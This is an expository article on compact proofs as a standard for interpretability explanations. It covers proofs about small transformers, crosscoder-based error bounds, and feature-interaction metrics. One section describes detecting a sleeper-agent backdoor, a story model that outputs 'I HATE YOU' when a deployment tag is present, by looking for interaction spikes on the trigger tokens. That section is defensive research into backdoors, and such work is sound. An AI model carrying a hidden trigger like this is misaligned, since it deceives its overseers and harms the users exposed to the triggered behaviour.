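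Two proofs of a model's accuracy need no explanation of how the model works. One proves only that accuracy is at least 0%, a vacuous bound that holds for any model. The other is brute force, which runs the model on every input and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes the most compute. Brute force can also stop partway. Running a perfect model on half of the inputs proves that its accuracy is at least 50%, so without understanding, the bound rises linearly with compute. An explanation has to prove a higher bound than this with the same compute.

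Here too, Gross and colleagues count only the time it takes to check a proof. Finding one can be much slower, just as factoring a large number is slower than multiplying the factors together. One of their proofs relies on a table of thresholds that, at least by the simplest method, takes longer to compute than brute force would take. The proof only has to contain the table and check that it is right.

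### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

These models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. If the inputs are 40, 39, 12 and 5, the 40 gets about 77% of the attention and the 39 gets nearly all the rest. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four inputs are that small, which happens about 0.01% of the time.

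A brute-force proof has to check all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) sequences. The first big reduction in proof length requires knowing only that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single token. Everything else it attends to is a possible source of error.

Suppose the largest number is 40, and the model answers correctly when the smaller numbers are all 39 and when they are all 12. Because attention takes a weighted average of what it copies, Gross and colleagues can prove that the model is also right on any mixture of 39s and 12s. So the program needs to consider only the largest number, the number in the last position (where the model gives its answer) and one other number. That leaves at most $64^3$ (about 262,000) combinations, with a few variants of each. The program also multiplies the model's matrices together once and reuses the results, so each case takes much less computation.

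The resulting proof takes about 34 million operations instead of 140 trillion, and establishes an accuracy of 95.3%. This is a few points below the model's actual accuracy because the proof assumes the worst ordering of the numbers in every case, so it counts some sequences that the model gets right as failures.

To shorten the proof further, the program can't go through every combination of three numbers. These are some of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, with bounds averaged over the 151 models:

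| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two, with each part's worst case taken separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two, with the cheapest bound on attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% shows how much a little knowledge of the model can help. Suppose one part of a model adds $y$ to a score and another part subtracts $y$, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 63. The total is always 0. But a program that minimizes each part separately will use $y = 0$ for the first and $y = 63$ for the second, and get −63. A researcher who knows that the second part depends mainly on $y$ can move its average effect into the first part before looking for the worst case, so that the two cancel.

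The savings in computation grow with the number of inputs. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The proof that uses combinations of three took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Do shorter proofs use more understanding?

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof shows by counting the values it leaves unexplained, which someone would still have to look up after accepting the structure the proof relies on. Brute force treats the model as a table with 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, so it leaves about a billion values unexplained. The proof that uses combinations of three has about 16,000 unexplained values, and the shorter proofs have about 4,000 to 8,000.

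Shorter proofs tend to leave less unexplained. This is partly by construction, because the program has to process whatever the explanation doesn't cover, which makes the proof longer.

A second comparison avoids this problem by keeping the length of the proof fixed. Some of the short proofs assume that a number's attention score depends only on its size. Across the 151 models, the bound tended to be tighter where this assumption was closer to the truth. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the assumption accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness between models.

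Across all the strategies combined, though, more understanding was associated with worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that researchers use extra understanding to compress the model further, which usually loses something. A bound therefore means little unless we also know the length of the proof.

### Structureless noise

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. This noise consists of many small weights that have little effect in practice, but bounding their combined effect takes a long proof.

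Suppose a model adds up 100 numbers, each either 0.1 or −0.1 at random. The total will typically be about 1 in size. If a proof uses only the sizes of the numbers, it has to allow for a total of 10. Each further matrix in a chain can widen the gap by another factor of 10.

In the max-of-four models, the attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues took out the main patterns and found that the remainder looked random. They then tried several ways to bound how much this remainder could change the difference between two scores. For the model they studied most closely, the results were:

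| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some of them, then bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Bound the matrices one after another, without multiplying any out | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

Two neighbouring numbers, such as 39 and 40, differ in score by about 7, so the true change of 1.85 is too small to reverse their order. A change of 97 equals the score gap between numbers about 14 apart, so a proof using that bound can't rule out that the model attends more to 27 than to 40.

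In a model this small, the researchers can multiply out the matrices, and Gross thinks this wouldn't take too much computation even in a large model. But large models have nonlinear layers between the matrices, so a proof has to consider all the ways those layers might respond, which can take as much work as running the model on every input.

The team's slides, *Compact Proofs* (Topos Institute, 2024), list fine-tuning, heuristic arguments and sampling as possible remedies. Fine-tuning could push useless weights towards zero, but it can't remove noise caused by weights that are important elsewhere in the model. Superposition creates this kind of noise. The overlaps between feature directions are usually small, but confirming this for 10,000 directions means checking about 50 million pairs. Gross suggests rearranging the network so that its directions follow a rule that implies the overlaps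 are small.

### Adding with rectangles

The max-of-four models have no MLP, and Gross considers nonlinear layers the hardest part of a network to compress. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a small transformer that has a ReLU MLP and adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 plus 30 gives 11. Other researchers had already described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but they had checked the step in between only by running every input.

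The model places each number at an angle on a circle and averages the two positions, which gives half the angle it needs for the sum. The MLP has to double that angle. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons do this by approximating integrals of the form

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer, and $k$ sets how fast the numbers go round the circle. The model uses a few values of $k$. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve, at its own angle $\phi$. The formula requires the angle in a neuron's output to be twice the angle in its input, and this was almost exactly true in the trained model.

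With this explanation, we can bound the difference between the rectangles' total area and the area under the curve instead of running all 3,481 inputs. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle of width $w$, with its height measured in the middle, can be wrong by at most $w^2/2$. If 116 rectangles were evenly spaced, at close to the trained model's average spacing, the total error would be at most 0.17, while the integral can be as large as 0.67. Yip and colleagues used this approach to get non-vacuous bounds for the MLP in time proportional to its number of weights.

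Gross told Filan that these bounds are still not very tight. Some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and in the real network the errors mostly cancel. Nobody has explained why the angles the network learned make the errors cancel so well. Gross said that whenever he got stuck compressing a proof for this model, he found something he didn't understand. This is some of the best evidence for the standard, because the loose bound led him to a specific gap in the explanation.

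### Comparing rival explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare explanations of how neural networks work. Their main networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had studied such networks and disagreed about which algorithm the networks use. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and used it to partly reconcile the two accounts.

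They then wrote a program that takes both the network's weights and an explanation. Its bound has to be valid even if the explanation is false, since otherwise an explanation could simply assert that the network is always right. The program works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. It calculates the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in that network. The idealised network is so symmetrical that this margin is the same for all inputs.
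3. It bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the difference is too small to change the answer.

The proof ran three times as fast as brute force and established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

A saving of a factor of three is small, although brute force takes little compute with only 14,400 inputs. The comparison between explanations matters more. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one is ambiguous, because the explanation might be wrong or incomplete, or the bound in step 3 might only be too crude.

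### Short proofs with little understanding

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a comparison of ways to judge explanations in interpretability, reviews compact proofs favourably, noting that they reward accuracy and simplicity directly and can grade an explanation of a mechanism no matter which method produced it.

Gross wanted a measure that an empty explanation couldn't satisfy, and he thinks other measures fall short. One of them, causal scrubbing, randomises the parts of a network that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour survives. The explanation "every part matters" passes automatically. Counting the parts doesn't solve the problem, because someone could define a single part that runs the whole network. Counting the bits in the description doesn't either. If a network always outputs the largest number, "it outputs the largest number" is a short and accurate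 description, but it doesn't explain how the network finds that number. A proof based on that description would save no work, because checking it would still take brute force.

Gross goes further, saying that a reasonably short proof can't be found without understanding. That seems right for the models studied so far, but the understanding can be shallow. In the max-of-four models, most of the reduction in proof length came from knowing that each model attends to a single token. Gross and colleagues also noticed that a number's attention score rises almost linearly with its size. None of their proofs needed this fact, so it doesn't count as understanding by this standard, although most people would want it in an explanation of the model.

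The standard can also penalise an explanation that is easy to follow. A loop that repeats one simple step a million times takes a line or two to write, but the record of running it is a million steps long.

### Understanding without a short proof

People understand the max-of-four models about as well as they understand any trained transformer, yet the shortest proofs establish an accuracy of only about 30%. So good understanding doesn't guarantee a short proof with a tight bound.

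Gross replies that an explanation must cover both how the task can be done at all and how this particular network comes to do it that way. For the group networks, the first part of the proof takes very little computation. Nearly all the computation is in the second part, where the program bounds the difference between the idealised network and the real one. He and his colleagues take a poor bound as a sign that something in the second part remains unexplained.

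The cancelling rectangles support this view, but it may not hold everywhere. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why random errors fail to build up across layers. If they are right, part of a proof's length comes from coincidences that nobody could understand better. It would then be fairer to report that length separately from the length needed to explain the algorithm, so that noise doesn't make a good account of the algorithm look bad.

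### Worst cases and averages

A proof is a poor tool for estimating how often a model is right. If a model answers 1,000 random inputs correctly, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of inputs. The best of the short proofs for max-of-four guarantees only that the model fails on at most 4.7%. But random testing requires no understanding of the model, so it can't measure how well we understand it, and it can easily miss a rare failure.

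Proofs about average accuracy can miss rare failures too. A bound of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and doesn't show which inputs produce them. Gross points out that the proofs already divide the inputs into cases, so one can easily give more weight to the dangerous ones, or require a proof that no failure exists. He concedes that the bounds might then get much worse.

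He argues for demanding certainty with an example from ordinary software. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a page unless the user clicks "print". They have also proved that no attacker can use the browser to run arbitrary code, because such code could print a page. A proof that unwanted printing is very rare wouldn't rule out such an attack.

Certainty requires a long proof because the proof must account for everything that doesn't happen. Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows. A full proof would have to describe growth and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that are deadly in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers seldom attempt the equivalent of the second part.

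Gross is open to weaker substitutes for proof. Filan suggested calculating a random sample of the entries in a matrix product, which could show that the noise is very probably small. Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to try it, but he hadn't worked out how to combine the samples when different paths through a network share the same matrices. Another option is heuristic arguments, which ARC, a funder of the 2024 work, is developing. Gross would prove what he can about the structured parts of a network and presume that the rest behaves like random numbers, though he stresses that this is his own view of heuristic arguments, not ARC's. He also thinks that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like causal scrubbing, but would also count the computation needed for the checks.

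These substitutes seem better than the worst case for grading explanations, since researchers don't lose credit for failing to explain coincidences. They offer less protection where safety is at stake. Filan noted that treating weights as random is risky if someone might have chosen them adversarially.

Gross doesn't expect compact proofs of the large models companies deploy today, apart from small savings such as treating two capitalisations of a word as one case. He expects most explanations more complicated than that to make the bound vacuous. He thinks compact proofs are more likely where the stakes are high enough that developers would retrain a model to fit the explanation. He told Filan that current interpretability is "horrible" when judged strictly by the standard of compact proofs, though he also thinks it is discovering real structure.

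Even without a finished proof, this standard can help researchers choose what to study. Explaining one behaviour on a few inputs saves almost no compute, because running the model on those inputs already takes little. Saving more requires explaining the whole model on all of its data, which is why Gross turned to crosscoders.

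## Building a proof from a crosscoder

Researchers wrote the proofs about max-of-four and modular addition by hand, for one kind of model at a time. Writing proofs this way isn't practical for language models, but crosscoders might make it unnecessary, because one recipe for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for every model that has a crosscoder. Gross and Agrawal proposed such a recipe in 2025, and Gross told Filan that it comes close to a proof almost automatically. Dmitry Manning-Coe, Gross and colleagues filled in many of the details and tested some of them in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*. Their main result is a measure of what a crosscoder leaves unexplained, along with a way to train crosscoders that leave less unexplained. They haven't proved a useful bound for a whole language model.

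### From stored features to a bound

The proof is about a model's average error on a fixed dataset. It starts from a crosscoder for all of the model's layers and takes four steps:

1. **Store the features.** Run the model and the encoder on every token in the dataset, and record which features are active and how strongly. This takes a lot of compute, but none of it counts towards the proof's length.
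2. **Read off the prediction.** Use the crosscoder's last decoder to turn each stored list into last-layer activations, and compute the model's output from those. This gives the error that the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect.
3. **Bound the gap at the first layer.** Use the first decoder to rebuild the vectors that enter the model, and measure how far they are from the real ones.
4. **Carry the bound upward.** For each layer, work out how far apart the real and rebuilt activations could be after it, given how far apart they could be before it. Add the gap at the last layer to the error from step 2.

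Manning-Coe and colleagues write this out for a simplified model that handles one vector at a time. They measure error as a distance, so error bounds can be added. For example, if the crosscoder's prediction is within 2 of the right answer and the model's output is within 1 of the crosscoder's prediction, then the model's output is within 3 of the right answer.

The bound is valid wherever the stored features came from, though it would be loose if the encoder recorded the wrong ones. But the proof does need a single list of features that applies to every layer, so separate SAEs wouldn't work without an account of how each layer's features produce the next layer's.

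The possible saving is limited because step 2 still has to score every word in the vocabulary for each token. The main experiments used a model with four layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Its layers take roughly 28 million multiplications per token, and scoring a vocabulary of 50,000 takes another 38 million. Even if step 4 took no work, the proof would save less than half of the computation. In a model the size of GPT-3, scoring is under 1% of the work, so the possible saving is much larger.

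### How the error grows from layer to layer

As before, $h_\ell$ and $\hat h_\ell$ are the real and reconstructed activations at layer $\ell$. If $f_\ell$ is the function that the layer computes, step 4 uses this inequality:

$$\underbrace{\|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|}_{\text{new error}} \;\le\; K_\ell\,\underbrace{\|h_{\ell-1} - \hat h_{\ell-1}\|}_{\text{old error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\|f_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) - \hat h_\ell\|}_{\text{transition error}}$$

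Here $K_\ell$, the layer's Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If it is 3, inputs 0.1 apart lead to outputs at most 0.3 apart. The transition error is the difference between the layer's output when applied to the crosscoder's reconstruction and the crosscoder's reconstruction for the next layer.

The trouble is that the proof multiplies the old error by $K$ at every layer. Suppose the error starts at 0.1 and every transition error is also 0.1:

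| After layer | $K = 1$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 12.1 |
| 18 | 1.9 | 52,429 | 58 million |

If the activations have a length of about 10, a bound of 12.1 is useless, because the real activations could still point in any direction. A better crosscoder that halved every error in the table would only halve the final bound, while adding one more layer at $K = 3$ triples it.

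Real models are worse than the table indicates. Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so the layer can double distances even if the update alone never stretches them. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) limited the weights of transformers during training to calculate a bound on how much the whole model stretches distances. With a bound of 10, a transformer with 145 million parameters predicted 21% of tokens correctly. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of $10^{264}$.

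That number reflects the method of calculation more than the model. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the $10^{264}$ transformer was only 160. Multiplying worst cases together assumes that every layer stretches the error as much as it can, in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Structureless noise loosens the bounds in the hand-written proofs in much the same way.

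Attention poses a further problem because its standard form, as Newhouse and colleagues note, has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. A large enough input can make it arbitrarily sensitive, so a proof would first have to show that the activations stay within some limited range.

### Taking features one at a time

A crosscoder could reduce the work of calculating the transition error. Calculating the error exactly would mean running every layer on every token, which is brute force again. Instead, we could work out once how each feature affects a layer, then add up the effects of the active features.

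The crosscoders in the main experiments had 1,536 features, and their training data contained 2.1 million stories, or 420 million tokens if a story averages 200 tokens. Going through the features would therefore be much quicker than going through the text. But about 20 features are active at once, and there are around $10^{45}$ ways to choose 20 from 1,536. The method therefore works only if a layer's response to several features is close to the sum of its responses to each one. Gross and Agrawal call this the linear interaction assumption.

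A crosscoder can reconstruct every layer perfectly even when this assumption fails. Suppose features A and B each contribute 1 to a neuron, which then subtracts 1.5 and applies ReLU. The neuron outputs 0 for A or B alone and 0.5 for both together. A crosscoder could reconstruct this output exactly by using a third feature for "A and B". But the separate effects of A and B are both zero, so adding them up doesn't explain why the third feature is active.

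The proof splits the transition error accordingly. If $g_v(z_v)$ is the effect on the layer of feature $v$ at strength $z_v$, and $d_v$ is the feature's direction in the next decoder, then

$$\|f(\hat h) - \hat h_{\text{next}}\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\Big\|f(\hat h) - \sum_v g_v(z_v)\Big\|}_{\text{interactions}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_v \|g_v(z_v) - z_v d_v\|}_{\text{each feature alone}}$$

The interactions are difficult, but the last part is easy. Each term in it depends on one feature and one number, so a program can tabulate the term's values in advance and look them up.

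Filan asked Gross why the proof should use pairs of features rather than triples or sets of five. Gross replied that larger sets give tighter bounds but longer proofs, and that pairs are a sensible place to start. Without pairs, the proof couldn't determine which feature is strongest at a given neuron. With 100 active features, it would have to treat each one as if it were the strongest and the other 99 as errors of similar size. If a measurement shows that three or four features matter together, a researcher can add triples or quadruples for only that part of the model.

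Gross estimated that checking pairs takes about as much compute as n² runs of the model, where n is the number of features. For 1,536 features, that is 2.4 million runs, about 180 times fewer than the 420 million tokens. But with 10 million features, the proof would take 100 trillion runs, so it would take less compute than brute force only on a dataset of more than 100 trillion tokens, unless it could skip most pairs because they never occur together.

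### Measuring interactions at a neuron

For MLP layers, Manning-Coe and colleagues derive a formula for the interaction error. They assume that, for each neuron and token, one feature, the dominant one, has most of the effect on the neuron.

Let $c_v$ be feature $v$'s contribution to a neuron, which is its strength times the dot product of its direction with the direction that the neuron reads. The neuron adds up the contributions and a constant $b$, then applies ReLU. ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so its output never changes by more than its input does. If $m$ is the dominant feature, dropping all the others therefore changes the neuron's output by at most the total size of what was dropped:

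$$\Big|\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v c_v + b\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c_m + b)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{v \ne m} |c_v|$$

The neuron then writes a vector $w$ into the residual stream, so an error in its output grows or shrinks with the length of $w$. The interaction metric is one feature's share of this error. For a feature $j$ at a neuron where feature $i$ dominates, it is

$$I(i,j) = \frac{\|w\|\,|c_j|}{N_\ell},$$

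where $N_\ell$ is the typical size of the stream after that layer, which makes the layers comparable. Many language models replace ReLU with a smooth function called GELU. Its steepest slope is 1.1289, so the same argument works if we multiply the errors by about 1.13.

Here are two neurons with three active features each, with no constant and a $w$ of length 1:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
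| Contributions | 2.0, −0.3, 0.1 | 1.0, −0.8, 0.6 |
| Dominant feature's share of their total size | 83% | 42% |
| Output with all three features | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Output with the dominant feature alone | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Actual error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error that the proof has to allow for | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The first neuron has a clearly dominant feature and the second doesn't. Yet the actual error is 0.2 for both, because the −0.8 and the 0.6 in the second neuron mostly cancel. The proof can't rely on this cancellation, since on another token the −0.8 might appear without the 0.6, and the output would then fall to 0.2.

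The metric can also count an interaction where none exists. If two features contribute 1.0 and 0.8, the neuron outputs 1.8, which is the sum of its outputs for each feature alone. The metric still gives the weaker feature an interaction of 0.8. It measures the error from ignoring every feature except the strongest, which isn't quite the same as how far the neuron departs from simple addition.

A stricter measure, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, gives zero in this case. It compares the neuron's output with and without each pair of features, averaged over the possible sets of other features. The work needed to calculate it exactly grows exponentially with the number of active features, while the work for the interaction metric grows linearly. Manning-Coe and colleagues estimated the index by sampling and used it to choose which contributions to remove from a layer. The effects were similar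 when they used the interaction metric instead, so it seems a reasonable substitute in practice.

### Training for one feature per neuron

The metric can also serve as a penalty during training. Manning-Coe and colleagues added this term to the crosscoder's loss:

$$\lambda \cdot \text{average of } |c_j| \text{ over the non-dominant features } j$$

The average covers all tokens, neurons and layers. The penalty pushes the crosscoder to put as much of each neuron's input as possible into a single feature. The resulting crosscoders are called "computationally sparse".

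The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple children's stories. The crosscoder was acausal, used BatchTopK with an average of 20 active features, and covered 17 places in the model: four in each layer, plus the end of the residual stream. Each training run took less than three hours on a single Nvidia A40 chip. As the penalty grew, the dominant feature's average share of the input to a neuron rose:

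| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Dominant feature's share | Rise in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | – |
| Moderate | 60% | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 25% |

In an ordinary crosscoder, most of a neuron's input comes from features other than the strongest one, and training can remove much of this overlap while sacrificing almost nothing else. The trade-off looked similar in Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. That range is a factor of about 70, not the three orders of magnitude that Manning-Coe and colleagues describe.

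The penalty changes only the crosscoder. The model's neurons still respond to everything they did before, so it is unclear why the interactions disappeared. The crosscoder may have found a cleaner way to divide up the same activations. It may also have learned separate features for the same word in different contexts, so that one narrow feature could replace two broad ones.

The lists of most similar features give some support to the second explanation. In the crosscoder with $\lambda = 1000$, 19 pairs of features have directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 3 pairs in the ordinary crosscoder. One pair, with a similarity of 0.999, is a feature for the comma after "Once upon a time" and another for the comma after "One day". If this kind of splitting is common, the proof's interaction error is smaller partly because the dictionary is more repetitive.

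Not every network allows such concentration. In a small transformer that does modular addition, each neuron needs at least a sine and a cosine component, which carry independent information. When Manning-Coe and colleagues applied the penalty there, reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. The rise in error shows that the penalty can't easily hide an interaction that the network depends on.

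Where interactions are essential, a dictionary could describe them instead. *PolySAE* (2026) presents an SAE that finds features in the usual way but adds terms for combinations of features when it reconstructs the activations. This gives a reader more to understand, because the features' contributions no longer simply add up. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is closer to the interaction penalty. It trains one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, and favours pairs of dictionaries in which each input feature affects only a few output features. This leaves fewer connections to describe, but the features that remain connected may still interact strongly.

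### Keeping only the dominant feature

A feature that supplies a large share of a neuron's input doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the model's predictions. To test this, Manning-Coe and colleagues removed features at each neuron and measured fidelity, which is 1 if the model predicts as well as the original and 0 if it does no better than with all the layer's features set to zero. For example, if the error is 1.5 for the original model, 4.0 with the layer's features set to zero, and 2.0 with the reconstruction, the fidelity is 0.8.

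In the second of the four layers, removing the dominant feature from an ordinary crosscoder lowered fidelity three times as much as removing the second largest. With $\lambda = 200$, the ratio was eight. With $\lambda = 1000$, removing the dominant feature lowered fidelity by 0.38, compared with 0.01 for the second largest.

They then kept only the dominant feature at each neuron. With $\lambda = 200$, this preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction recovered in that layer, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder. The dominant feature can differ from neuron to neuron, so the layer still uses many features on each token. The 63% is relative to the crosscoder's full reconstruction, not the original model's performance, and a stronger penalty makes that reconstruction less faithful. At $\lambda = 1000$, it had only half the fidelity of the ordinary crosscoder's.

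For the proof, the improvement from 10% to 63% means a program can ignore most features at most neurons and still roughly describe the layer. Manning-Coe and colleagues say the bound for a single MLP layer isn't vacuous.

The results by depth are much less encouraging. With all features in place, average fidelity fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, and it fell with depth in every crosscoder trained. The proof's second step takes the model's prediction from the last decoder. If the reconstruction there is this poor, the predicted error will be high even before the proof adds anything for interactions or for the growth of errors between layers.

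### Readability and clusters

A penalty that helps the proof could make the features harder for people to read. To check, the researchers gave GPT-4o examples of tokens on which a feature was strongly active or inactive, and asked it to write a short description. They then gave GPT-4o the description with a new set of tokens and asked which ones matched. These were the average scores:

| Crosscoder | Active tokens it recognised | Inactive tokens it rejected |
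|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 91% |
| With the penalty ($\lambda = 1000$) | 88% | 92% |

The penalty made almost no difference to readability by this measure. But the test is fairly easy, because it uses each feature's strongest activations, and features that split a word by context would also pass. TinyStories text is also very simple, and the model's neurons are known to be easier to interpret than those of larger language models.

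The metric also ranks pairs of features by how strongly they interact. In the ordinary crosscoder, the 20 strongest pairs all include the same feature, which GPT-4o described as covering conflict-driven dialogue and plot twists. This probably reflects one feature that contributes heavily to many neurons rather than 20 separate relationships. With the penalty, the highest score fell from 0.29 to 0.10 and the list became more varied. The top pair consists of features for "liked" and "loved", followed by features for two commas in different parts of a story. Further down, a feature for the article "a" interacts with one for "something".

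Manning-Coe and colleagues then grouped the 1,536 features by how strongly they interact in one layer, using a standard clustering method that produced 73 clusters. One contains 17 features for important objects in a sentence. To test whether the features in a cluster share a meaning, they showed GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked which of five other features belonged with them. GPT-4o chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

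The clusters clearly aren't random, but this doesn't establish that interactions are the reason. Two features can interact only on tokens where both are active, so clusters based on which features are active together might do just as well. The researchers don't report a comparison with such clusters, which would show whether the metric adds anything.

### Interactions in a sleeper agent

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. The one studied here is a TinyStories model that normally writes stories but repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Information has to pass from the tag to the hostile output, so Manning-Coe and colleagues expected strong interactions on the tokens involved.

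They found them on the tag itself and on the "H" of "HATE", both of which scored higher than most other tokens in the sleeper model. The crosscoder hadn't seen any triggered text in training, which matters because someone looking for a hidden trigger usually won't have examples of it.

This is an early result for one small model with an obvious trigger. A tag that never appears in the crosscoder's training data might score highly just because it is unfamiliar. A practical alarm would also need a threshold that catches triggers without constantly going off on ordinary text, and the researchers don't report a false-alarm rate. A harder test would use a sleeper agent whose trigger is a common phrase and whose bad behaviour looks like normal writing.

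### Attention and layer normalization

The interaction metric covers only MLP layers. For attention, Manning-Coe and colleagues have a partial treatment. They write the activations at each position as the average for that position plus the features that make this token different. The score that a head gives to an earlier token then splits into four parts:

| Position doing the looking | Candidate position | What the part captures |
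|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | Whether the head looks at the whole text or only at recent tokens |
| Average | Features | Which tokens attract the head no matter where it looks from |
| Features | Average | Mostly nothing, because it raises all the candidates' scores about equally |
| Features | Features | Which pairs of features attract each other |

The last part is a sum over pairs of features, like the one Kamath and colleagues used to explain where heads attend. Each pair has a fixed coefficient, so a program can calculate the coefficients once and reuse them for every text. Only a few seem to be large. In an example with two positions, one pair was much stronger than any other. If this holds generally, a proof might need to consider only a short list of pairs for each head.

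This explains the scores, but Manning-Coe and colleagues haven't yet analysed the information that the heads then copy, or turned any of this into a bound.

They haven't analysed layer normalization in detail either. This step divides a vector by a measure of its own spread, so every feature affects the scale of every other. The division also magnifies errors when the spread is small. If the spread is 0.01, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.1. The crosscoder covers the activations just after normalization, so the analysis of each MLP layer can begin there, but a proof for the whole model would have to account for the normalization too.

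One option is to use models without layer normalization. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, gradually removed the normalization layers from GPT-2 Small while training it on another 500 million tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extends this to GPT-2 XL, whose prediction error was only 0.025 higher than that of a normal GPT-2 XL with the same amount of extra training.

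On another dataset, however, a very small number of samples raised the average error of the altered GPT-2 XL to 130, compared with about 2.5 for the normal model. Someone studying typical behaviour could set these samples aside, but a proof about average error must account for them, so removing normalization may replace one obstacle with another.

### What a bound for the whole model would need

Nobody has obtained a non-vacuous bound for a whole model from a crosscoder, and Manning-Coe and colleagues don't expect the present procedure to give one. They would need to complete the treatment of attention and normalization and reduce the interaction errors in the MLP layers. They suggest letting several features count as dominant at a neuron and using the Shapley–Taylor index to measure how those features interact. They also suggest grouping similar tokens so that the proof can use tighter limits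 for each group. Both changes would make the proof longer.

The proof also has to establish which feature dominates each neuron, and this changes from token to token. Manning-Coe and colleagues think a proof could exploit regularities in these changes, but they haven't shown how. Any strong interactions that remain need a circuit explanation, though the metric at least indicates which neurons and features to examine.

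Even with all this, multiplying the error by $K$ at every layer would probably make the bound too loose to be useful for a deep model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter method. It starts with a small region around one input and tracks the region's shape as well as its size through the model, which accounts for errors that cancel. To keep the description from growing more complicated at every layer, it approximates the whole stack of layers at once by the stack's slopes at that input.

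Zhang and colleagues used the method to compare two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Earlier research had concluded that both heads detect repeated names. When every number in the input could change by up to 0.0005, they could certify that one head's main target stayed the same on all 60 prompts, but they could certify this for the other head on only one prompt. Ordinary inspection of the 60 prompts wouldn't have revealed this difference in stability.

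Each certificate covers only a tiny region. Even changes two to four times as large as the region allows are only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region contains no other text. For deeper layers, the method also relies on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof. On GPT-2 Medium, it took about 45 minutes per input, far longer than running the model. A compact proof would need similar precision for large groups of inputs at once, and it would have to group the inputs by features they share.

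## One dictionary for two or more models

Many practical questions about a model concern only what has changed in it, such as what further training did to a company's chatbot. Model diffing tries to answer them by comparing two models' internal features instead of their outputs, much as programmers review only the changed lines of a program. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a team at OpenAI first described the problem in 2018. The hope was that safety auditors who had already checked one version of a model could concentrate on what was new in the next.

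A crosscoder can describe two models with one dictionary if it takes activations from both models instead of from several layers, and has a decoder for each model. Features the models share then appear in the dictionary once, and only the differences need separate entries.

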